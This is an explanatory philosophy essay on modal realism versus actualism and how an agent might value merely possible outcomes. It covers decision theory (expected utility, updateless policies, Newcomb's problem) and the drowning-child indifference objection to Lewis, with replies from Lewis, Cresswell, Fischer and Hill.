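# Modal realism, actualism and caring about merely possible outcomes

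## What possible worlds are said to be, and how an agent can value them

A friend promises Ruth $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The coin lands tails, so she gets nothing. Is the $100 she would have won worth anything to her?

The $100 is a merely possible payoff, meaning a gain or loss that does not occur in the actual world but would have occurred had things gone differently. Philosophers discuss such outcomes in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be or could have been, with every detail settled. Ruth's coin landed tails in the actual world, but in some other possible worlds it landed heads and she has her money. How much she should care about that money seems to depend partly on what those other worlds are. According to modal realism, the view of the American philosopher David Lewis, they exist as concretely as ours does, and the money in them is real. According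 to actualism, everything that exists is actual, and talk of other worlds is about representations, abstract objects or properties that belong to this one. The constant-weight view lies between these two. It holds that only one world is actual, that other possible worlds exist too, and that the agent cares about them at one fixed, reduced weight.

The idea of possible worlds goes back to Leibniz, who held that God chose the best of infinitely many and made it actual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds*, the idea became widely used among philosophers only in the 1960s, when logicians used it to state when sentences about possibility and necessity are true. "Possibly, Ruth wins" is true if Ruth wins in at least one possible world, and "Necessarily, Ruth wins" is true if she wins in all of them. The logic doesn't depend on what the worlds are, so it leaves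 open whether a world where Ruth wins contains anything for her to care about.

### Modal realism

Lewis (1986), in *On the Plurality of Worlds*, gave the fullest defence of the claim that every possible world exists. On his view, our world includes everything at any distance from us in space or time, such as ancient Romans and dead stars, and other worlds are things of the same kind. Bricker (2014), in *David Lewis*, explains that a world on this account is an object whose parts all stand in spatial or temporal relations to one another and to nothing else. Nobody can travel between worlds. Worlds are also causally isolated, meaning that nothing that happens in one affects another, so a winner in another world could not send Ruth her $100.

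Lewis also needed enough worlds to match every possibility, since his theory couldn't account for a possibility that had no matching world. To provide them, he relied mainly on a principle of recombination, which is roughly that anything can exist with or without anything else. If there could be a dragon and there could be a unicorn, then some world contains duplicates of both. Some of the worlds Lewis posits match Ruth's exactly until the coin is in the air and then differ from it.

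The woman who collects the money in such a world is not Ruth. Lewis's worlds share no parts, so each person belongs to only one world, and he analysed what might have happened to a person in terms of her counterparts. Ruth's counterpart in another world is the person there who resembles her closely, and more closely than anyone else there does. That person represents what Ruth might have done or been. "Ruth could have won" is true because in some world a counterpart of hers wins. As Bricker notes, the counterpart relation depends on similarity, so which people count as counterparts can vary with the context. If Lewis is right, the $100 exists but somebody else has it, and Ruth's interest in it looks more like an interest in a twin's good luck than in her own bank balance.

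Lewis held that nothing is special about the actual world. On his indexical theory, "actual" works like "here", which refers to wherever the speaker is. In the same way, "the actual world" refers to the world that the speaker inhabits. Ruth therefore speaks truly when she calls the tails-world actual, and so does her winning counterpart when she calls the heads-world actual. Lewis thought the strongest evidence for the theory was that it explains why nobody can seriously doubt that they are actual, since on this theory Ruth knows that she is actual in the way she knows that she is here.

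Lewis first argued for possible worlds from ordinary speech. People agree that there are many ways things could have been besides the way they are. Taken at face value, that sentence commits them to the existence of "ways things could have been", which Lewis proposed to call possible worlds. By 1986 he argued from their usefulness instead. Mathematicians accept sets because sets give them one stock of objects in which to interpret the whole of mathematics, and Lewis thought worlds could do something similar for philosophy. He used them to explain possibility, counterfactual conditionals ("if the coin had landed heads, Ruth would have won"), the content of beliefs, and properties. His explanation of possibility didn't presuppose it, since he defined a world by spatial and temporal relations alone. "The hypothesis is serviceable", he wrote, and he counted that as a reason to think it true.

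Lewis did not count this as a decisive reason. A rival theory might bring the same benefits with less objectionable commitments, and he admitted that his own conflicted severely with common sense about what exists. Bricker (2006), in *Absolute Actuality and the Plurality of Worlds*, accepts concrete possible worlds but refuses to infer their existence from the benefits of positing them, because he thinks wishful thinking is no more rational in metaphysics than in everyday life. He argues instead that someone who thinks about a solid gold dodecahedron stands in a relation to something, and that a relation requires both of the things it relates to exist. If no actual gold dodecahedron exists, the object of the thought must be a merely possible one. This argument depends on the premise that thinking about a thing is a genuine relation to it, which an actualist has good reason to deny.

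Adams (1974), in *Theories of Actuality*, raised two objections to the indexical theory. One is that people ordinarily take the actual to be more real than the merely possible, and value things accordingly. A reader may grieve for a character in a novel, but nobody really thinks it bad that evils occur in a non-actual world, or good that joys do. On the indexical theory, Henry Kissinger and the Wizard of Oz differ only in how they are related to us, which Adams found very hard to accept.

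His other objection concerns prediction. Suppose someone writes, "Actually, men will land on Mars by 2100," and the same act of writing occurs in many worlds with the same history up to that moment, some with a later landing and some without. If "actually" means "in the world where this act of writing occurs", it picks out no single world, and the prediction is neither plainly right nor plainly wrong. Lewis could avoid the problem by holding that each event, like each person, belongs to only one world, so that the writer's act picks out a unique world. Adams replied that people don't think of themselves this way, because they suppose that the same person has several possible futures. The objection gives anyone who accepts Lewis's account of "actual" a strong reason to accept his counterparts too, and with them the result that the winner of the $100 is somebody else.

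### Actualism

An actualist can agree that there is a possible world where Ruth wins, but she denies that this commits anyone to a second universe. Adams holds that any true statement about non-actual worlds must reduce to a statement about things that exist in the actual one. Hard actualists say that there are no non-actual worlds and treat them as a helpful fiction. Soft actualists, including Adams, say that there are such worlds, built out of what the actual world contains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Metaphysics* groups these constructions under "ersatzism", from the German word for a substitute, and its list includes versions that use sentences, propositions or properties.

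In the simplest version, a world is a consistent set of sentences in some very rich language, to which no further sentence can be added without contradiction. If Ruth says "There is a world where I win", her sentence means that some such set contains the sentence "Ruth wins". But it is hard to find a language that can describe every possibility. Adams instead used propositions, which are what sentences express and which need not all be expressible in any one language. He called a set of propositions a "world-story" if it contains one member of every pair of contradictory propositions and all its members could be true together. On this version, Ruth wins in some possible world just in case the proposition that she wins belongs to some world-story. The actual world is the one whose story is entirely true.

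Adams illustrated this consequence with pain. For him to feel pain in some possible world is just for a proposition to belong to a certain set, whereas feeling pain in the actual world is simply feeling pain. On this account, Ruth's win in another world likewise consists in a proposition belonging to a set, so it doesn't give anyone more money.

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga built worlds from states of affairs, such as Ruth's winning $100 or there being more than ten planets. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a state of affairs is an abstract object that exists whether or not it obtains, meaning whether or not things are that way. One state of affairs includes another if it could not obtain unless the other did, and precludes another if the two could not both obtain. A possible world is a state of affairs that could obtain and that includes or precludes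 every other. "There is a world where I win" means that at least one of these total states includes Ruth's winning. Such a state exists here and now but does not obtain. If it had obtained, Ruth herself would have won, not a counterpart of her.

In *Possible Worlds*, Stalnaker (1976) argued that a world is a way things might have been, which is a property that the universe could have had. He used Lewis's own argument from ordinary speech against him. If a possible world is a way things could have been, as Lewis had said, then the actual world should be the way things are, which is a property or state of the universe. But Lewis identified the actual world with the universe itself, "I and all my surroundings". A property can exist even if nothing has it. Ruth's claim that "there is a world where I win" therefore requires only that there be a way for the universe to be in which she wins, and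 there can be such a way although no universe is that way.

Stalnaker was also willing to accept the indexical analysis of "actual". He argued that an account of what a word means does not settle what exists. A solipsist, who believes that only he is real, can accept the usual account of the word "you". Fictional characters are right, from their own point of view, to insist that they are real, but that point of view is itself fictional, so it makes no difference to what is real. Lewis had argued that because every world is actual from its own point of view, no world is special. Stalnaker rejected this inference, denying that there is a neutral standpoint outside all the worlds from which to compare them.

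Actualists believe in fewer things than modal realists do, but they leave more ideas unexplained. Adams's sets are those whose members could be true together, and Plantinga's states of affairs are those that could obtain, so both use possibility to say what a possible world is. Stalnaker complained that Adams had also left the notion of a proposition obscure, and Adams himself called it the weakest point of his theory. Actualists also have trouble with people who do not exist but could have. An actualist can say of Ruth that she might have won, because Ruth is actual, but cannot talk in the same way about a child whom nobody ever conceived. Plantinga's answer was that for every possible person there actually exists a property of being that very person, even if nobody ever has it. Stricter actualists deny that there are such properties for people who never exist.

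None of these difficulties makes the $100 any more real. Whichever version is correct, nobody outside the actual world holds the money. (In ethics "actualism" also names an unrelated view about obligation, on which what a person ought to do now depends on what she would in fact do later.)

### The constant-weight view and absolute actuality

Someone might find Lewis's worlds credible and still feel that what happens in the actual world counts for more. The constant-weight view makes this feeling precise. On this view, Ruth's counterpart exists and has her money, and that is worth something to Ruth, but less than having the same money in the actual world. The discount is the same for every non-actual world, and nothing Ruth observes changes it.

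The constant-weight view requires that there be other worlds and that actuality be absolute, meaning that the actual world really differs from the others in being actual, regardless of where the speaker is. Actualists hold that there are no other worlds to give weight to. Lewis holds that there are, but on his theory, calling a world actual only says that the speaker lives there. Giving the actual world special weight could then only be partiality towards one's own world, like a preference for one's compatriots.

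Bricker defends this combination under the name "Leibnizian realism". He agrees with Lewis that merely possible worlds are fully determinate and that their inhabitants have the same sorts of qualities as we do, so a merely possible gold dodecahedron is made of gold. Unlike Lewis, he holds that actual things belong to a fundamental kind of their own. On his view, being actual is not a quality like mass or colour, and two worlds could have all the same qualities even though only one was actual. Bricker leaves open how many worlds are actual, whereas the constant-weight view follows the older tradition and allows exactly one. Lewis thought the position untenable, mainly because its adherents could not know that they were in the actual world.

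The claim about reduced weight goes beyond Bricker's thesis about what exists, because it concerns what an agent values. Stating it exactly requires some decision theory.

### Expected utility, priors and policies

Decision theorists represent how much an agent values an outcome by a number, its utility. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In terms of worlds:

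EU(act) = the sum, over all worlds w, of P(w) × U(act, w)

P(w) is the probability that w is the actual world, and U(act, w) is the utility of the act's outcome if w is actual. Suppose Ruth must pay $40 to join the toss, and she values money in proportion to its amount. If the coin lands heads she is $60 better off, and if it lands tails she is $40 worse off. The expected utility of paying is 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10. Staying out is worth 0, so she should pay.

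An agent's prior is the set of probabilities she assigns before making an observation. To update, she rules out the worlds that the observation excludes and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Suppose the friend picked the coin at random from two, one fair and one two-headed. Ruth's prior covers three kinds of world: fair coin and heads (1/4), fair coin and tails (1/4), and two-headed coin and heads (1/2). She sees heads, which excludes the worlds with tails and leaves a total of 3/4, so she divides each remaining probability by 3/4. The fair coin now has probability 1/3 and the two-headed coin 2/3.

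A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it might meet. For example, suppose Ruth watches the first toss and may then bet on a second toss of the same coin, winning $40 on heads and losing $60 on tails. She can bet or decline after heads, and bet or decline after tails, so she has four policies. After a first heads, the chance of a second is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, and the bet is worth 5/6 × 40 − 1/6 × 60, or about $23.33. After a first tails, the coin must be the fair one, and the bet is worth −$10. On the prior, the first toss lands heads with probability 3/4, so the policy of betting only after heads is worth $17.50, compared with $15 for always betting, $0 for never betting and −$2.50 for betting only after tails.

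The best policy here is for Ruth to do in each situation what she would also choose after updating, because what she would do after tails doesn't affect what she gets after heads. In cases where it does, the two methods can lead to different choices. This happens in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks an agent for money if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, it pays her a prize only if it predicted that she would pay after losing. An updateless agent picks the policy that is best by the prior and keeps to it whatever she observes. She still counts payoffs in worlds her observations have excluded, weighted by their prior probability, whereas an agent who updates gives those worlds probability zero and so ignores their payoffs.

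### Causal and evidential reasons

The formula for expected utility is ambiguous because an act may cause an outcome or only be a sign that it will occur. Decision theorists disagree over which of these gives a reason to act. Causal decision theorists count only what the act would cause, while evidential decision theorists judge the act by how good the news would be if one learned that one had done it.

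The standard test is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he predicted that the agent would take it alone, and has otherwise left it empty. For an evidential theorist, taking the closed box alone is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. A causal theorist answers that the predictor has already acted. If the chance that the closed box holds the money is one half, taking it alone is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000, and the $1,000 difference is the same whatever the chance.

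Lewis's worlds are causally isolated, so nothing Ruth does can cause a gain or loss in another world. Her choice may still be evidence of what her counterparts choose, since they resemble her so closely. Hill (2022) argues in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem* that a modal realist deciding whether to prevent an evil therefore faces a variant of Newcomb's problem.

### Which worlds exist, and which worlds the agent cares about

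Before the toss, the metaphysics makes no difference to Ruth's decision. A modal realist and an actualist can both count the $100 at half its value, since for all Ruth knows the coin will land heads in her own world. Bricker observes that people weighing their options always consider each world on the assumption that it is actual. It would be absurd to tell someone that acting differently would have left her worse off because she would then have been merely possible. The modal realist and the actualist can disagree about how Ruth should value the $100 only once she knows the coin has landed tails.

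Which worlds exist and which worlds Ruth cares about are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. A modal realist can believe that her counterpart has $100 and not care, just as a person can believe that a distant country is prosperous and not care. An actualist can believe that nobody has the $100 and still act on the policy that was best by the prior, because she wants to be an agent whose choices would have turned out well however the coin had landed. Inferring that Ruth should care about a world because it exists requires a premise such as that equally real people matter equally, and inferring that she should be indifferent to a world because it doesn't exist requires the premise that only what exists can matter. Both premises are claims about value, and Ruth could change her mind about either without changing her view of what exists.

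## A drowning child, if every possible world exists

A child called Righty is drowning. Roz could easily row out and rescue her, nobody else can, and Roz knows all this. Mark Heller (2003) used the case in *The Immorality of Modal Realism* because it is so clear what Roz must do. He held that any metaphysical theory on which she may walk on by is false, and he thought modal realism was such a theory. If every possible world exists, a counterpart of Roz faces the same choice in another world and does the opposite, so one child will live and one will drown whatever Roz does.

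The case tests the premise that equally real people matter equally. Someone who accepts both that premise and modal realism seems to have no reason to prefer a rescue in this world to one in another. An actualist avoids this difficulty because she thinks nobody drowns in any other world.

### The indifference argument

Adams raised the problem in 1974 by asking what is wrong with making an evil actual if it will occur in some other possible world anyway. He doubted that anyone who held the indexical theory could give an ethically satisfying answer, and he took people's strong disapproval of such acts as a further sign that they regard actuality as absolute. Later writers turned his question into roughly the following argument.

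1. Every way a world could be is a way some world is.
2. Roz could save the child, and she could also leave the child to drown.
3. So if Roz saves Righty, a counterpart of hers leaves a child to drown, and if Roz leaves Righty to drown, a counterpart saves a child.
4. So the total of good and evil over all the worlds is the same whatever Roz does.
5. Every child counts equally, whichever world the child is in.
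6. So Roz has no reason to save Righty.

Since the conclusion is absurd, Heller rejects modal realism. The first premise is Lewis's principle of plenitude, which Wilson (2021) observes that Lewis treated as important but never defined exactly. The indifference argument needs only a weak version, which supplies a world for each of the two things Roz could do. The argument also assumes, for simplicity, that there is only one world of each kind. Counterparts of Roz save the child in countless worlds, but the differences between those worlds, such as a seagull flying overhead or one more stroke of the oars, don't matter morally.

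"Total" may be the wrong word here. If infinitely many children drown across the worlds and infinitely many are saved, there may be no sum for Roz to change, and one more rescue would not alter either number. Heller referred instead to the overall pattern of good and bad that happens to people, which is safer. The argument requires only that the same worlds exist, with the same things happening in them, whether Roz rows out or not.

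In *Robert Adam's Indifference Objection to Lewis' Modal Realism*, a thread on a philosophy forum, sordavie (2004) responded to the complaint that it is wishful thinking to reject a theory of what exists because its moral consequences are unwelcome. The response restates the objection as a proof by contradiction. We ought to act in some ways and not others, and this really matters. If modal realism were true, it wouldn't matter, so modal realism is false. The premise is that Roz has an obligation, not that it would be nice if she had one. However, Miller (2006) points out in *Morality in a branching universe* that philosophers disagree about whether a moral claim can ever refute a metaphysical one. Someone with strong independent grounds for modal realism could start from modal realism and conclude that Roz was never obliged to do anything. Lewis accepted neither conclusion, because he thought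 the argument failed.

### Lewis's reply

Lewis answered Adams in "A Road to Indifference?", a section of his 1986 book. He granted that nothing we do changes the sum of good over all the worlds, but denied that this sum is what we care about. He started with self-interest. A person who wants to live wants to live herself, and other people living in other worlds would not satisfy that want. Lewis called such a want egocentric, because it sets a condition for her to satisfy and not one for the whole system of worlds. A want about the whole system would be futile, since the system could not have been different. Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, compares a person who enters a lottery. She knows that someone else will win if she doesn't, but this is no comfort because she wants to win it herself.

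Lewis thought that moral aims are egocentric too. Roz wants to be someone who rescues the child in front of her, and that depends entirely on what she does. Reality as a whole will contain rescuers and bystanders whatever she chooses, but Lewis told his reader that such a choice "still matters to you". He allowed that there is a problem for an especially pure utilitarian, for whom morality consists in maximising the total good regardless of where it is and who enjoys it. Everyone else can say that the evils in other worlds are not ours.

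Lewis meant "egocentric" less harshly than it sounds. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that Lewis's broad sense of the word also covers concern for one's family, country or planet. Lewis was also suspicious of impartial ethics. He wrote that "an ethics of our own world is quite universalistic enough", and added that it was probably too universalistic, because it betrayed people's particular affections. Nolan finds this hard to combine with Lewis's theory of rational choice, on which a rational agent always maximises expected value. If a good person often should not maximise the good, then a person who is both good and rational must be maximising something else. In Roz's case the two views fit together fairly easily. Her utilities measure what she cares about, so if she cares about her own conduct and about Righty, saving Righty maximises her expected utility even though it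 does not change the sum over all worlds.

Lewis's reply depends on his view that nobody exists in more than one world. If Roz existed in both worlds, she would be a rescuer in one and a bystander in the other, and she could not make herself a rescuer in both. On Lewis's view, however, the people who let children drown in other worlds are only her counterparts, so their conduct does not make her a worse person. Pruss (2001) argues in *The Actual and the Possible* that modal realism faces an ethical problem whether or not people exist in more than one world.

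Cresswell accepts what Lewis said about self-interest but finds it strange when applied to morality. In discussions of poverty in poor countries, people often say that we are responsible for our own, which is a substantive moral claim that many reject. On Lewis's view, a child in another world is just as real as a child in a poor country, so a modal realist who thinks distance is irrelevant to morality needs to explain why the boundary of a world is different.

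One obvious difference is that nobody can do anything for a child in another world. Miller proposes that a person has a moral claim on Roz only if that person exists and is causally connected with Roz in some way. Nobody in Lewis's other worlds meets this condition, which explains why Roz has no duties to them. Miller then applies the condition to the philosopher Storrs McCall's theory of time, on which every physically possible future is a real branch of our own universe, and all but one of the branches vanish as time passes. The people on those branches are real and causally connected with us, so on Miller's condition they have moral claims. A woman who decides not to conceive a child may then wrong a person who ceases to exist because of her decision. Anyone who adopts Miller's condition to explain the ordinary view about Roz must therefore accept some very unusual conclusions if McCall's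 theory is true.

Another objection is that Lewis saved too little of ethics. Pruss (2021), discussing many-branch quantum theories together with Lewis's worlds, argues that if total reality is the same whatever we do, we relieve no suffering and add no joy. Preventing an evil only changes which branch we inhabit. On this argument, only the part of ethics concerned with the agent's own duties survives, which is about half of it. But this assumes that an act has no consequences unless it changes total reality. If Roz rows out, Righty lives, and that is a consequence of her act even if another child drowns in another world. A utilitarian who adds up welfare within her own world will still tell Roz to save the child for the usual reason. She just can't justify leaving out other worlds by saying that nobody lives in them.

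In the forum thread, sordavie also makes a charge of inconsistency. Lewis explained causation by counterfactuals, and counterfactuals by what happens in nearby worlds. So if Roz wants to cause good and not evil, she has to think about what happens to her counterparts, and sordavie concludes that her concern is not egocentric. But sordavie confuses using something as information with caring about it. A sailor studies a chart to avoid the rocks without worrying about the chart's safety. Roz can likewise consult the worlds where she stays ashore to find out what her rowing would achieve, without caring about the people in them.

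### Heller's two planets

Heller thought that Lewis's reply overlooked the central point, and he argued this with a case set in a single world. Roz and Righty are on Earth. Another woman, Lisa, has travelled to a distant planet called Faarov, where a child called Lefty is drowning. Only Roz can save Righty and only Lisa can save Lefty. Before they choose, the two women are in identical mental and brain states. The first physical sign of each woman's choice will be that an electron in her brain goes into a spin-up state if she chooses to save the child, or a spin-down state if she chooses not to. The laws of nature link the two electrons so that they always have opposite spins. It is therefore physically impossible for both women to save the children, or for both to fail to.

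Suppose Roz knows all this, including that Lefty will drown if she saves Righty and live if she lets Righty drown. Heller thinks that Roz may then have no clear obligation to save Righty. His general rule is that it is wrong not to save a child unless someone else will save another child who would drown if you saved the first. He then argues that modal realism puts everyone in Roz's position all the time. He thinks it doesn't matter that a law of nature connects Roz with Lisa while nothing physical connects Roz with her counterpart: "What matters is the inevitability, regardless of why it is inevitable."

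Heller needs only the claim that it would be permissible for Roz to stay ashore, not that she has a duty to. That claim is at least arguable when Lefty's life is at stake, though a reader may feel that Roz should still save the child she can see.

Cresswell agrees with most of what Heller says about Faarov but denies that it has anything to do with modal realism. For Lewis, to say that something happens in another world is just to say that it is possible. So when Heller says "If I don't save the child, my counterpart will", a modal realist should understand this as "If I don't in fact save the child, I might have done". That possibility is part of why Roz would be to blame, not an excuse, because if no counterpart of hers saved the child, she could not have saved the child either. Faarov, by contrast, is part of the actual world, and what happens there could have been otherwise.

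Cresswell adds that obligations can be stated in terms of worlds without any view of what worlds are. On one such account, Roz ought to save Righty if some world open to her in which she saves Righty is better than every such world in which she doesn't. This gives the right answer whether worlds are universes or sets of sentences. But because the account ranks worlds one at a time, it relies on the assumption, which Heller disputes, that Roz should attend to how good her own world is and not to how good all the worlds are together.

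The translation into possibilities also doesn't remove the reason to care about the other child. If Lewis is right, the fact that Righty might have drowned consists partly in a real child's drowning in another world. A person who cares about drowning children has some reason to care about that child, even if her death also plays a role in a theory of possibility. Cresswell thinks a theory of possibility cannot have moral consequences, because obligations are contingent and modal realism, if true, is necessarily true. But necessary truths often bear on what people ought to do. For example, mathematics determines how much load a given bridge design will bear under given physical laws, and an engineer who gets the mathematics wrong may kill people.

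Cresswell also tries to turn the argument against actualists. For an actualist, every world except the actual one is abstract. Suppose that in one of these abstract worlds it is raining and someone ought to help. Whatever she does, another equally abstract world contains the alternative. If that cancelled her obligation, the sentence "if it were raining, she ought to help" could never be true. The actualist can answer that nobody in an abstract world suffers, and that the sentence is about what people would be owed if it rained, when they would be concrete. Cresswell replies that "concrete" must then work as "actual" does in Lewis's theory and be true of each world from that world's own point of view. An actualist can accept this about the word "concrete", as Stalnaker did about "actual", without accepting that another world contains a drowning child.

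### Fischer's two kinds of judgement

In *The Moral Objection to Modal Realism* (2017), Fischer concedes more to Heller. He compares the choice to a hostage case. Roz can save the child near her, or she can stay ashore and so save the child whom her counterpart would otherwise leave to drown. The counterpart acts freely and is responsible for her own conduct, but this is no consolation to the child in her world. Fischer thinks that if we take every world into account, nobody could fault Roz for either choice. It would not even be absurd for her to regret having saved Righty.

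Fischer then denies that this should trouble anyone who shares Lewis's moral outlook. People normally ignore non-actual people when they make moral judgements, and judged that way, Roz must save the child. He compares this to a theory of knowledge on which what a person knows depends on which possibilities the context allows her to ignore. In ordinary conversation she may ignore the possibility that a demon is deceiving her, so she knows that she has hands. If she takes the demon seriously, she no longer counts as knowing this. In the same way, "Roz must save the child" is true in contexts where we may ignore the inhabitants of other worlds, which is nearly all of them. The judgement that takes those inhabitants into account does conflict with common sense, but so does the claim that talking donkeys exist, and Lewis had already accepted that conflict.

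Whether this works depends on why Roz may ignore the inhabitants of other worlds. A person who ignores a remote possibility of deception usually thinks it is false, whereas a modal realist thinks the other child is really drowning. Fischer answers that someone with Lewis's moral outlook has little or no reason to take that child into account, so he relies on that outlook as Lewis did. Fischer shows that a modal realist can keep her ordinary judgements if she isn't a pure utilitarian, but he doesn't show how a pure utilitarian could keep them.

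### Hill's reply from Newcomb's problem

Hill offers a reply that even someone who counts every child equally could use. Lewis, Adams, Heller and Fischer all accept that if modal realism is true, Roz's act makes no difference to the total. Hill thinks they accepted this too quickly, because there is more than one way to make a difference.

Hill starts from Newcomb's problem, the choice between taking only a closed box and also taking a second box that holds $1,000, and he makes the predictor perfectly reliable. Following Lewis, he notes that it doesn't matter how the predictor foresees the choice. She might, for instance, have watched a replica of the agent make the same choice, in which case what the agent can win depends on what the replica did.

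| | Closed box holds $1,000,000 | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Take the closed box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |

One act dominates another if it has a better result in every column. Taking both boxes dominates, since it brings $1,000 more in each column. Lewis and other causal decision theorists regard this as decisive, while evidential decision theorists would still take only the closed box.

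Hill sets out Roz's choice in the same form.

| | Counterpart saves | Counterpart does not save |
|---|---|---|
| Roz saves | two children saved | one saved, one dead |
| Roz does not save | one saved, one dead | two children dead |

In each column, one more person survives if Roz saves, so saving dominates. The only difference Hill sees between the two problems is that the replica does whatever the agent does, while the counterpart does the opposite of what Roz does. He considers this difference irrelevant. In both problems, a person can learn from her own choice what the other has done, but cannot cause it.

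Each child saved counts as 1 and each child who drowns as 0, and p is the probability that the counterpart saves. A causal theorist keeps p the same for both acts, so saving is worth 1 + p and not saving is worth p. Saving is better by one life, whatever p is. An evidential theorist uses a different probability for each act, because whichever act Roz chooses, the counterpart certainly does the opposite. Saving is then worth 1 + 0 = 1 and not saving is worth 0 + 1 = 1, so on the evidential view Roz should be indifferent.

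The tie depends on certainty. If the counterpart does the opposite only with probability q, then saving is worth 1 + (1 − q) and not saving is worth q, and saving comes out ahead by 2(1 − q). At q = 0.99 that is 0.02 of a life, which is small but enough to settle the choice. Evidential reasoning yields indifference only because plenitude appears to guarantee that there is a counterpart who does the opposite. (Giving other worlds any less weight than one's own would also break the tie.)

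Hill concludes that if taking only the closed box is right in Newcomb's problem, the indifference argument is a serious threat to modal realism. If taking both boxes is right, a modal realist can defend saving the child in the same way. Hill is undecided about Newcomb's problem, but Lewis was confident that an agent should take both boxes. Hill therefore thinks that Lewis overlooked an answer to Adams in his own work.

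### A counterfactual about all the worlds

A causal theorist needs a counterfactual as well as the table. In Newcomb's problem, it is that if the agent were to take both boxes, the closed box would not be empty when it would otherwise have been full. For Roz, it is that if she were to save Righty, no child in any world would be left to drown who would otherwise have been saved. Hill recognizes that Lewis's own theory raises a problem for this second claim.

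According to Lewis, a counterfactual "if A were true, C would be true" holds if some world where A and C are both true is closer to ours than any world where A is true and C is false. Closeness depends first on avoiding large breaches of our physical laws, then on matching our world exactly over as large a region as possible, and last on avoiding small breaches. The claim about the boxes easily meets this condition, because the predictor has already filled or not filled the closed box, and changing its contents would breach physical law. The claim about Roz, however, concerns all the worlds together, and no possible world contains all the others. The second half of the claim is therefore true in no possible world, so by Lewis's rule the claim is false.

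To get round this, Hill brings in impossible worlds, following the philosopher Barak Krakauer. Krakauer treats these not as further universes but as sets of structured propositions, which are ordered sets made out of possible worlds, their parts and relations. A set of structured propositions can represent impossible things, including a single world that contains all the others. Krakauer also extends Lewis's ranking to cover impossible worlds. The first priority is to minimise breaches of the laws of logic, and the second is to minimise breaches of the laws of metaphysics. Physical laws and matches of particular fact come next, in much the order that Lewis gave them.

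In an impossible world where Roz saves Righty, her act could change what her counterpart does in two ways. There might be a hidden necessary link between the two acts, but this breaches a law of metaphysics, because Lewis's principle of recombination rules out necessary connections between distinct things. Or Roz's act might cause the counterpart's act. This breaches a law of logic, because it is a contradiction for one of two causally isolated worlds to affect the other. Supposing that the worlds are not isolated breaches a law of metaphysics instead. An impossible world where the counterpart does what she would have done anyway involves none of these breaches. Hill takes the two sorts of impossible world to be equal in every other respect, so the worlds where the counterpart's behaviour doesn't change are closer, and the claim about Roz comes out true.

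It may seem odd to judge what would happen to all the worlds by looking at something that merely represents them. Hill replies that Lewis does the same for individuals. Hubert Humphrey lost the 1968 American presidential election, but on Lewis's view, a counterpart who wins represents him as winning. Hill argues that if a counterpart can stand in for Humphrey, a representation can stand in for the whole collection of worlds.

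Hill also uses the comparison with Newcomb's problem to answer Heller. Heller claims that inevitability matters whatever its source, which resembles an argument that the philosopher John Leslie gave for taking only the closed box. Leslie imagined a universe with two perfectly symmetrical halves, where his double does whatever he does. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he need only throw a stone at one in his own. Leslie held that this was as good as causing the other bird's death. Causal theorists reject his reasoning, and Hill says they should reject Heller's for the same reason. This reply will not persuade someone who finds Leslie convincing, and it does not explain away the judgement about Faarov. Many people who would take both boxes may still feel that Lefty's fate gives Roz a reason to hesitate.

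Another objection is that Roz's connection with her counterpart is stronger than the connection in Newcomb's problem. A predictor's success is contingent, while modal realism seems to make it necessary that someone does the opposite of what Roz does. Hill again appeals to recombination, replying that Roz and her counterpart are distinct, so no necessary connection holds between them and each act is only evidence of the other. He admits that it is then mysterious how the worlds come to be arranged so that the two always act differently. But he thinks a necessary connection between people in different worlds would also be mysterious, and would contradict one of Lewis's central doctrines.

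### Can Roz make the whole collection better?

Roz knows that two of the four outcomes in Hill's second table will not occur, since exactly one of the two women will save a child. This knowledge alone does not defeat the appeal to dominance. An agent who faces a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem also knows that she will not get $1,001,000, and causal theorists tell her to take both boxes anyway. They compare what each act would cause under each hypothesis about things she cannot influence, including hypotheses that her choice will turn out to rule out.

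But the columns must describe something independent of Roz's act. If "counterpart" means "whoever does the opposite of Roz", the columns depend on the rows by definition, and the dominance argument fails. Hill has to mean a particular woman in a particular world, who acts as she does regardless of what Roz does. On that reading, the table is sound by a causal theorist's standards.

The comparison with Newcomb's problem is weaker for the total. A predictor who has always been right could have been wrong, so a payout of $1,001,000 was possible. Suppose that Roz in fact saves Righty and that the counterpart in the table lets her child drown. If Roz had stayed ashore and the counterpart had still let her child drown, both children would have drowned. If only these two worlds matter, no world would then have contained a rescue. But a rescue was possible, so an impossible world of this kind breaches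 plenitude, which for Lewis has as good a claim as recombination to be a law of metaphysics. An impossible world where Roz and the counterpart exchange roles keeps one rescue and one drowning, so it doesn't breach plenitude. It is therefore far from clear that the two impossible worlds are equal apart from the breaches that Hill counts against the exchange.

Hill's argument is stronger if there are many worlds exactly like each of these two. Then Roz could stay ashore while every other woman acted as before, and some world would still contain a rescue. One child would be worse off and nobody better off, which is plausibly a change for the worse even if infinitely many children are saved either way. But if there is only one world for each complete way a world could be, the objection from plenitude stands. If Roz stayed ashore, her world would duplicate one that already exists, and no world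 would be the way hers is when she rescues the child.

In either case Lewis held that it is not contingent which worlds there are. On his view, "the whole collection would have been worse if Roz had stayed ashore" can at most be a truth about an impossible situation, like a claim about what would follow if 9 were prime. It doesn't give Roz the power to improve the collection. Cresswell's analysis of the choice supports this. Roz is deciding whether to save Righty, which is contingent. She cannot be deciding whether someone saves a child in a particular world, because that is a fixed fact about that world.

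A causal theorist can therefore defend the rescue without Hill's impossible worlds. If Roz rows out, Righty lives, and nothing Roz does harms anyone in another world. That is reason enough for someone who judges acts by the good they cause, but not for the pure utilitarian, who values only the state of the whole collection of worlds, because that collection is the same whatever Roz does.

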